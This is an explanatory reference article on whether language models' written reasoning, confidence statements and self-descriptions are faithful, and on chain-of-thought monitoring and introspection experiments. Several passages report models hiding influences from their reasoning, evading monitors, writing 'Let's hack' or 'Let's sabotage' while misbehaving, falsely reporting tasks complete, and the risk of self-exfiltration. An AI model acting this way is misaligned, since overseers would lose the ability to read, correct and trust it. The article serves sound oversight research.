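# How far current AI systems can show their reasoning, estimate their confidence and model themselves

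## What it means for an AI system to explain, rate and describe itself

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions in ordinary language, and they can also produce text about how they reached an answer, how likely it is to be right, and which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. People act on this text. A doctor may skip a check because the model wrote "95% certain". An engineer supervising an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) may read its reasoning to see whether it is following its instructions.

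It is hard to establish whether the text deserves that trust, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that such writing teaches a model how to act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

### From text to activations to the next word

A language model converts each token of its input, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" are different in a sentence about a river than in one about money. A small feed-forward network then reworks the numbers at each position separately. The lists of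 numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations.

A layer adds to what it receives and does not overwrite it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as h(n) = h(n − 1) + F(h(n − 1)), meaning that the state after layer n is the state before it plus whatever that layer computed from it. Information from an early layer can therefore survive to the end. Researchers can also add their own numbers to the running sum while the model is running, and several experiments on self-report depend on this.

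After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. The model produces the sentence "I am 80% sure" the same way it produces "Paris is the capital of France", and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the 80% is based on any internal state of confidence.

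Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters after each batch of predictions. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoner by showing it examples of instructions with good responses, then rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the reward by testing whether the answer is correct. Neither phase of this standard process includes a check on whether what the model says about itself is true.

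Post-training nevertheless changes those accounts. Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less accurate, possibly because the systems that score answers during this training rate confident ones higher. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their inner states, and that variants Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better. A poor result on a self-report test can thus reflect how a model was trained to respond more than what it is able to do.

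Chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. It helps because every token goes back in as input. One pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of successive operations, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can start the next pass from there. Most of this text is in human language, so people can read it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this gives overseers an imperfect way to spot an intent to misbehave. It is imperfect partly because attention lets later positions read the activations at earlier ones as well as the words, so part of what shapes an answer may never appear in writing.

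### Three statements about one answer

Suppose a user asks which of three antibiotics is least likely to interact with warfarin, a blood thinner. The model first writes out its steps: the liver clears warfarin with a certain enzyme, co-trimoxazole and metronidazole block that enzyme, and nitrofurantoin does not. It then answers "nitrofurantoin", says it is 80% sure, and adds that it is weak at questions about dosage. The answer is right, but the model's explanation, confidence estimate and description of itself could all still be false.

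The steps are faithful if they match what actually produced the answer. This is the sense of truth that matters for oversight, and it is separate from medical correctness, since every sentence about the liver could be accurate and still have played no part in the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says the prompt should affect the answer through the written reasoning, whereas in unfaithful reasoning some influence bypasses it. If the user had mentioned that a pharmacist recommended nitrofurantoin, and that remark alone had decided the answer, the explanation about the enzyme would be unfaithful.

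*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, counts reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on changed inputs matches what the reasoning implies. This criterion can be applied without examining the model's internals. In this example, the reasoning treats the enzyme as decisive, so if the patient took a blood thinner that this enzyme does not clear, the model should drop its objection to the other two antibiotics.

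Overseers can often manage without a complete explanation of a system's decisions if the system is monitorable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For example, a chain of thought that leaves out half the causes of a decision may still show that an agent is about to delete a patient's record.

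The 80% is a different sort of statement because no single answer can confirm it. Nitrofurantoin is either right or wrong, so the figure has to be checked against many answers. About 80% of the answers to which the model attaches 80% confidence should be right. This match between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can have either property without the other. A model that wrote "80%" after every answer and was right four times in five would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

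"80% sure" can also be read as a description of the model rather than the world. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether the certainty in a model's wording matches its internal confidence. One common way to estimate internal confidence is to run the same question many times. If the model chose nitrofurantoin in only 55 of 100 fresh runs, "80% sure" would overstate its confidence by that measure, even if 80% of the answers it labelled that way were correct.

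The remark about dosage describes a persistent tendency. In the plainest sense, it is true if the model scores lower on dosage questions than on other medical questions. But a model can describe itself accurately without inspecting itself. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. The remark about dosage might come from the many warnings about chatbots and medicines in the training text. If so, the model would keep repeating it even after an update fixed the weakness.

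A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own body, states, abilities or tendencies, which the system can use to predict itself, rather than just a collection of sentences about itself. Introspection is a narrower concept, meaning a report caused by the state it describes, and stricter definitions add further conditions.

A system can improve at one of the three abilities without improving at the others. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' stated confidence did not predict whether their answers were right. Among the leading proprietary models, it did predict how much their explanations helped an observer forecast their behaviour. Smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

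### Four kinds of test

Asking the model for more detail does not help much, because a true report and a confabulation (a sincere-sounding account of one's own workings that is not based on them) can be identically worded. People confabulate too. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Van Duijn and colleagues sort tests into three levels, which examine what a model does, what its activations encode, and whether the model uses that encoded information. *Monitoring Monitorability* divides its evaluations of chain-of-thought monitoring into intervention, process and outcome-property tests. For judging self-reports, it is more useful to sort tests by which rival explanation they can exclude, which gives four kinds.

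A model's report about itself can be checked against its behaviour. To check the remark about dosage, researchers can give the model several hundred dosage questions and several hundred other questions, and score both sets. To check the 80%, they can collect many answers with that label and count how many are right. Explanations are a little harder to check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures whether an observer predicts a model's behaviour better with its explanation than without it. An agent's report can sometimes be checked directly against the results of its work. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed that they were not.

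An accuracy test can show whether a system's report about itself is correct, but not how the system produced it. A system can pass by repeating a memorised sentence as easily as by observing the fact it reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that it is often hard to establish introspection from behavioural accuracy alone, and calls for evidence about the process inside the network.

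Privileged access is information that a system has about itself and that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a hungry person, who feels the hunger while everyone else has to infer it from a facial expression or a remark. Researchers test for privileged access in a model by giving an outside observer the same evidence and checking whether the model still does better.

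The paper's example is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then gave the prompt and the sentence to a different model, which could also work out the temperature, because wild prose suggests a high setting to any reader.

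The outsider can be much simpler than a language model. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model examples, and had it sort new sentences. The model's success seemed to show that it could read its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained small classifiers on the raw input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or beat the model. In a second experiment, they grouped the sentences in a way that still depended on the activations but no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would have got by always naming the larger group.

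This kind of test can rule out inference from public evidence only if the outsider is good enough at using that evidence. If the outsider is weak, the model can appear to have special access even when it relies on evidence available to anyone. Singh and colleagues note that even a real advantage in predicting its own answer may arise merely because the model runs the same computation that would produce the answer, without representing anything about itself.

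Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by changing something and observing the effect. One option is to change the input, for example by running the warfarin question with and without the pharmacist's recommendation. If the answer flips and the steps never mention the pharmacist, the steps have left out a cause. Researchers can also delete or alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret here, because removing a sentence about the enzyme does not remove what the model knows about the enzyme. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method by Tutek and colleagues that addresses this problem by making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, then checking whether its answer changes.

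Researchers can also make the change inside the network. In concept injection, they add the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and ask whether it notices anything. To get a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. With this pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

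Trials with no injection matter as much as trials with one, since a model that always claimed to notice something would score perfectly on injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models in this experiment gave no false alarms in one hundred trials without an injection. As a further precaution, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varies the position of the injection. It also scores only the first token of the model's decision, so that the model cannot get the answer from its own earlier words.

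An intervention with proper controls can rule out that a model's report is a fixed script or matches its state by coincidence, but it does not settle what the report tracks. In Lindsey's design, "something was injected" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any direct change to its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values exceeded a threshold would also detect many injections, but that would not count as introspection. As Lindsey acknowledges, the injection set-up is also unlike anything a model encounters in ordinary use.

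Researchers usually measure a model's internals directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's activations. For example, a probe might learn to distinguish the activations that precede correct medical answers from those that precede wrong ones. If it does this better than the model's stated confidence percentages do, the network contains information about its own reliability that those percentages don't reflect. The model's poor self-report then can't be explained by a lack of information to report.

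Probes have two well-known weaknesses. A powerful one may learn the task itself instead of reading the result from the model, and information that a probe can find may play no part in what the model does. To check for use, researchers go back to intervention and copy activations from one run into another, a method called activation patching. Van Duijn and colleagues give the measure:

Effect = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

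Each P is the probability of the target answer. Suppose the model gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 0.8 when the prompt mentions warfarin (the clean run) and 0.3 when it does not (the corrupted run). Copying one layer's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The effect is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8, so those activations carry most of the influence of the word "warfarin" on the answer.

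All this requires access to the network's parameters, which restricts most such work to smaller open models. This is one reason van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioural evidence on self-knowledge in language models as growing and the evidence from activations and mechanisms as sparse. For agents at work, they list a few behavioural studies and no studies of activations or mechanisms.

### How the evidence is graded

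The field has no agreed scale for turning such results into verdicts. The three grades in the conclusion are this reference's own.

*Demonstrated* means that an ability appears above chance in controlled tests, that researchers have replicated it in several model families, and that it is reliable enough to use in a stated setting. The definition requires several families because outside researchers cannot always repeat a test on the original models. Singh and colleagues, for example, could not rerun Lindsey's experiment directly because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the internals of the models it used. The definition requires a stated setting because usefulness depends on the task. Confidence scores that are too rough to quote to a patient may still be good enough to pick out the tenth of answers that a pharmacist should check first.

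*Partial* means that the ability is real but unreliable, narrow or dependent on special training. An effect that appears in one trial out of five is partial at best, even if the experiment is well controlled.

*Not shown* means that simpler explanations fit the results equally well. A model's correct estimate of its own temperature gets this grade if another model can make the same estimate from the same text. The grade describes the evidence and does not mean that the ability is absent. A model may fail a test because of the question's format. For example, van Duijn and colleagues mention models without post-training that cannot answer a psychological test in the required form but may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

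## The view that written reasoning is a usable record

The main statement of this view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and 39 co-authors. Although the chain of thought is imperfect, Korbak and colleagues want a monitor, usually a second AI system, to read it and flag suspicious passages. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely.

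Proponents of this view give two reasons to expect a model's written text to contain the relevant reasoning. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down to finish. On easier tasks, it could manage without writing but tends to write its reasoning down anyway. They consider this tendency much less robust than the need, since a model that can do without the text can also leave things out of it.

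### Why a long calculation has to pass through words

Models need to write out long calculations because of how their layers are connected. Attention can carry a partial result to later words, but only to higher layers. If layer 30 finishes a calculation at one word, layer 31 can use the result at the next word, but layer 1 cannot. Only the chosen token goes from the top layer back to the bottom. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore go through that token at some point.

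The steps have to be truly consecutive, because each layer can do an enormous number of operations side by side. A long list of additions looks sequential, but a model can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. A thousand numbers take only ten rounds. Repeated squaring is different. Start with 3, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 83, and do the same to the result:

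3 → 9 → 81 → 4 → 16 → 7 → 49 → 77 → 36

Here the fifth squaring cannot begin until the fourth has produced 16. (A model could memorise this particular sequence, which returns to 3 after 20 steps. For very large divisors, complexity theorists believe that there is no general shortcut.)

A toy model with four layers, each able to do one squaring, can get from 3 to 16 in a single pass. If it writes "16", the next pass can start from there and reach 36. A model that can do L steps per pass needs T/L passes, rounded up, to do T steps, and it must write an intermediate result after every pass but the last. A thousand squarings would take the toy model 250 passes and 249 written numbers. The calculation depends on those numbers, so changing the 16 to 17 would make the model end at 48 instead of 36.

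Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. Without written steps, it can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. They also trained transformers on repeated squaring and two other tasks that theorists believe are serial. Models that answered directly failed or needed a huge number of layers, while models that wrote out their steps needed only a few. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more.

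These theorems describe what happens as problems grow indefinitely, so they do not show where the limit lies for a real model. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that one such impossibility result would apply to a model with 7 billion parameters only if the prompt had more than 10^(10^34) tokens. Evidence about real models therefore has to come from experiments. Kurtulush gave three open-weight models the same questions with and without room to write out steps. Writing out steps raised their scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 0 to 5 on two sets of mostly factual questions. Within a benchmark, direct answers became less accurate as problems required more consecutive steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level.

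None of this guarantees that a person can read what the model writes. The toy model could write "heron" for 16, provided the next pass decoded it. Korbak and colleagues therefore add a premise about training. A model learns in pretraining to use words as people use them, because that helps it predict human text, and it largely continues to do so when it reasons. They call the combination the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently hard tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory depends on the architecture, but readability depends on how developers train the model and could be lost even if the architecture stays the same.

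### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that explains

In the squaring example, the model's computation depends on the numbers it writes down. But on the antibiotic question from the introduction, a large model may have read about warfarin and nitrofurantoin so often that it reaches the answer in one pass, before it writes anything. Its sentences about the liver enzyme would then be either a correct explanation of a decision it had already made or a rationalisation. The serial argument can't show which, because it applies only to steps that the model could not have skipped.

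Emmons and colleagues based their 2025 defence of monitoring on this distinction. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. In earlier experiments, models had often failed to mention a hint or bias that strongly influenced their answers. Emmons and colleagues replied that those models could have answered without any written reasoning, so the text could have been a rationalisation. They argued that the chain of thought becomes monitorable when it is necessary for reaching the answer.

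They also tested this, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). They chose settings in which models performed well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let a model do the task without a monitor noticing. The models struggled to do the task and avoid notice at the same time.

To find out which kind of reasoning a task involves, researchers usually make the model answer immediately. On school-level word problems, one of Kurtulush's models scored 23.1% without written steps and 91.1% with them, so many of its correct answers depended on the text. On a set of science questions, the same model scored 90.5% either way, so its written steps there may have been only commentary. But the test covers the task as a whole, so it can't show which parts of a chain of thought the model needs,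 which may be a single number among twenty sentences of explanation.

Written reasoning that only explains a model's behavior, and was not needed to produce it, can still be useful to an overseer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" as they misbehaved, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those models needed to write it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A stated intention to misbehave is informative whether or not the model had to write it. But harmless-looking reasoning on an easy task is only weak evidence that the model is not misbehaving, since it could have done the incriminating part in its activations.

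### The conditions its holders set

The argument applies only if the task needs written steps. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the gravest risks do, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself out of the company's servers, because the model would have to plan and avoid detection. They leave open whether this is true of all serious harms. As people hand more high-stakes work to AI systems, some harmful acts may take very little thought. Fewer tasks may also need written steps as models change. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

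A further condition is that developers have not trained the text to look good. They normally reward a reasoning model only for the final result, so a chain of thought that looks innocent earns no extra reward. If they also rewarded reasoning for being short, tidy or inoffensive, the reasoning might be less informative about how the model reached its decisions. Training the answer to please people may also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Even when developers reward only results, the text may drift away from readable English at a large enough scale.

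Some evidence suggests that models do not easily tailor their written reasoning to an audience. OpenAI asked frontier models to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and the models did badly.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train models directly for monitorability, as they already train for good behaviour, rather than avoid shaping the written reasoning. Its method restored much of the monitorability that some models had lost through other training, and it helped monitors predict the safety behaviour of models that had not lost it on three benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out shaping the reasoning, and say that it might sometimes be worth a small loss of monitorability. The disagreement is about whether rewarding monitorability makes a model disclose more of what drives its behaviour or only write reasoning that monitors score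 highly. Better predictions on held-out behaviour are evidence that the model discloses more, but this evidence is weaker if the model has a reason to hide something.

The remaining condition is architectural: the model must not be able to do its long calculations outside the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned this into a quantity called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, they calculated an upper bound of

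11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Going from about a thousand tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 operations, so a longer text gives the model hardly any more room for hidden consecutive steps. Some experimental models feed their final activations straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word. If nobody can read those activations, the depth is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps, and a thousand hidden steps make it about a thousand times as large.

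For other designs, the result depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once, then revises it over up to 48 rounds, usually 12 to 16. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are readable. If they are not, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

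This condition became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it picks a token. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people arguing about it had written the position paper together. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, objected that this was consistent with depth being a setting that OpenAI had kept low and could easily raise.

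*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a more basic objection from a third co-author, Geoffrey Irving. Specialists in circuit complexity had told him that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much, and that a limit in the hundreds is a "fake bound". This is a serious problem for the theoretical argument, and it applies to ordinary transformers as well as looped ones. The best reply is that, whatever a deep network could do in principle, the models Kurtulush tested failed at most of the mathematics when they could not write. But those were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for Astra.

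Depth is still useful for comparing designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their version of the measure, and that even fairly small models reasoning in activations could far exceed it. But they count text as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate the figure before training begins. A low depth therefore keeps the steps in the text but doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow them.

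### What would count against the view

The argument would cover fewer tasks if models began to solve long serial problems without writing out their reasoning. The view would be weakened more if models solved these problems in text that looked ordinary but carried a hidden meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers could do this in principle, and expect that a developer who trained a model to do it would eventually succeed. The view therefore assumes that normal training will not produce such a code.

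The most direct challenge so far comes from Bürger and colleagues, who found influences missing from reasoning that the model did need. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records from which to diagnose thyroid conditions. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, which excludes rationalisation of an answer it already had. Then they deleted one fact from the record and measured how much less often the model was right. From this they calculated

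R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% when the patient's sex is missing, R is 0.2, so sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. An adequate record would mention that influence at least as often. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason.

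One possible explanation is that the model needed to write for a different part of the task. For instance, it might convert laboratory values in writing, then let the patient's sex influence the answer in a single pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, kept it unchanged, and added the fact only when the model chose its answer. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must have come through the reasoning itself, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps, without appearing in the text.

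This refutes the simple rule that necessary reasoning is monitorable, but not the position paper, which says that the text may leave out relevant reasoning even on hard tasks. Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, that a consideration should become visible when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on it. That would explain why Emmons and colleagues found so little evasion, since their tasks very probably required sustained work on what the monitor was looking for. It would also make the chain of thought better evidence about plans than about biases. This rule is still a hypothesis. It would count against the rule if a model worked out a long plan in a chain of thought it needed and the plan did not show in the text.

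## The view that models have some access to their own states

A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the answer, as the thyroid experiment showed. If a model had some access to its own states, an overseer could ask it about what the text left out. Several researchers argue that current language models have such access, though it is narrow and unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose concept injection experiments supply much of the evidence, calls this access functional introspective awareness.

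The word "functional" limits the claim to what the model can do. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to feel anything, from access consciousness, the thoughts a system can report, reason with and use to guide its actions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that its experiments bear on access consciousness and do not show that the company's model Claude has experiences. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the activation patterns that Claude can report on, then asked what it was like to be Claude. The answers became flat and mechanical, but so did Claude's descriptions of someone else's experience in an imagined scene. Claude's vivid language about experience is therefore poor evidence that it has experiences.

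Introspection is disputed even in people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists tie it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Researchers who study it in models must first choose a definition, and they choose different ones.

### Four conditions for an introspective report

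Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions, one of which is accuracy. Claude failed to meet this condition when researchers asked how it had solved an equation. According to Scientific American, it gave the textbook method, which did not match what its network had done.

Another condition, grounding, is that the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model has been trained to say "I am a transformer-based language model", that statement is not grounded, because the model would say it whatever its architecture.

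Internality excludes anything the model could have worked out from its own earlier output. For example, a model that a user has jailbroken, or tricked into breaking its rules, may correctly conclude from its strange replies that it is in an abnormal state. That conclusion is useful, but it doesn't meet the requirement, because anyone reading the conversation could reach it too.

The remaining condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define precisely. Researchers could stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then ask the model what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer to that question, and the stimulation would then make "love" the next word. The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's state, and the model would not have inferred it from earlier text. But before producing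 the word "love", the network might not have represented the fact that the model was thinking about love. Lindsey requires the model to have represented that fact internally by the time it makes the report.

Lindsey did not test for such a representation directly, and calls this an important limitation. Instead, he asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" can complete the sentence "I am thinking about", but it does not by itself produce a "yes" to this question. For that, the network has to register something about its state, if only that it is unusual in the context. This is reasonable evidence of an extra step, but the step could be simple. Lindsey suggests a circuit that responds when activations deviate from their normal values for the context.

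### Looser definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They illustrate the definition using two exchanges with Google's Gemini models.

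Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Parts of the list could be loosely true; for instance, early rhymes do influence later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think imitation of what human writers say about their work is by far the most plausible explanation, so they don't count the list as introspection.

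The other exchange, mentioned earlier, was about sampling temperature. At a low setting, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and judged its temperature to be low. At a high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged its temperature to be high. People have no sampling temperature, so the model had no human reports to imitate. It also could not have learned the value in training, because developers set it when they run the model. The setting affected the model's judgement by changing the sentence it wrote. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, although they offer it as an illustration and did not measure how often the model was right. With simpler prompts, the model often denied having a temperature.

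This report fails Lindsey's conditions because the causal link runs through the written sentence. Comșa and Shanahan reply that, on some accounts of human introspection, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting what they do. They also suggest that a model could generate several answers to a question without showing them, compare them, and report how far they agree as its confidence. A user who saw only the final answer would learn something from that report. But outsiders can generate the answers themselves, or read the written sentence as Song and colleagues' second model did, so the looser definition gives little support to the hope that models could reveal what outsiders can't see.

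In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. For example, a model might say "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If its training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, any other model could draw the same conclusion from them. Without such corrections, the statement could be introspective. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for reports about internal states, because Binder and colleagues mostly study how a model would behave in some situation. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of the current evidence, set two stricter conditions.

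### Why a model might have access at all

Developers do not design language models to inspect themselves, so anyone who holds this view has to explain where the ability would come from. Binder and colleagues propose a simple explanation for how a model could predict its own behaviour, which they call self-simulation. The model already contains the mechanisms that would produce its answer, so it could run them internally and use the result to make its prediction.

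In their example, the model has to say what the second letter of its response would be if it were completing "Near the summits of Mount". Its middle layers compute the word it would produce, "Fuji". Later layers extract the second letter, and the model answers "u" without having written "Fuji". A different model can study thousands of the first model's answers and learn its habits. But if its own computation leads to "Everest", it may well answer "v". (The question asks for a letter because a model could supply the whole word just by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the sentence.)

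A model that simulates itself could also predict how often it would give each answer. Suppose a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. If it simulated itself perfectly, it would predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. Models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behavior came closer to such proportions than other models trained to predict that same behavior, although the training included only their most likely answers.

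This might also be how a model estimates its confidence in an answer. If its computation gives an answer a probability of 80%, later layers could turn that figure into the words "I'm 80% confident". Binder and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but they did not look inside the networks. Models may sometimes use a different mechanism. Lindsey cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about the person. A model that works this way can claim to know about someone without checking which facts it can retrieve.

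Standard post-training does not check what models say about themselves, but developers can add training that rewards this kind of self-knowledge. Cheng and colleagues, for example, built a separate dataset for each model to teach it to decline questions it would get wrong. Different models fail on different questions, so a model that follows a general rule such as "decline questions about obscure people" earns only part of the reward. It could earn more by using a signal from its own computation.

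Resistance to manipulation may have a similar effect. Users sometimes write the start of a model's reply themselves to get it to break its rules, and developers train models to resist this. Lindsey suggests that a model could detect the trick by comparing the words in the reply with what it had been about to produce. In IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, David Cox of IBM Research finds it unsurprising that a model can monitor its own processes to some degree, where this helps with the task it is trained for.

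A broader explanation is that models use the same internal information for reasoning and for reporting. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's account, introduces a method that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at once, and they make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

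They then split each concept's full activation pattern into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When both parts were scaled to the same strength, swapping the word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Some of this contrast follows from the method, which selects patterns for their effect on the model's output. But the patterns also matter for reasoning, which the method did not select for. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. A shared store of this kind is useful because one part of the network can write a result there once and many others can read it. The model would then need almost no extra machinery to report the result.

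The sport experiment does not meet Lindsey's requirement for a metacognitive representation, since the model might produce "rugby" in the same way it produced "love". Another Anthropic experiment shows that a report may cover only a small part of the network. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its report came from a real internal state, but a different part of its processing controlled the writing.

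Post-training changes what the store contains. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of medication without realising it is dangerous. Before post-training, the patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared only once the model began to reply, but after post-training they were active while Claude was reading the message. When the post-trained model plays a character, the patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active at the start of each turn, which Anthropic interprets as a kind of self-monitoring.

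### What truthful self-reports would be for

Binder and colleagues hope that introspection will help produce honest models, which accurately report their beliefs and their confidence in them. Even someone with a model's entire training data could not practically work out everything the model has learned, so a model that could report the limits of its knowledge would save people much testing. The researchers would also like to ask models about hidden assumptions and about goals their developers did not intend. A model may have an advantage over outside researchers in answering such questions, because it already has mechanisms that use its internal representations, while outsiders first have to learn to decode them.

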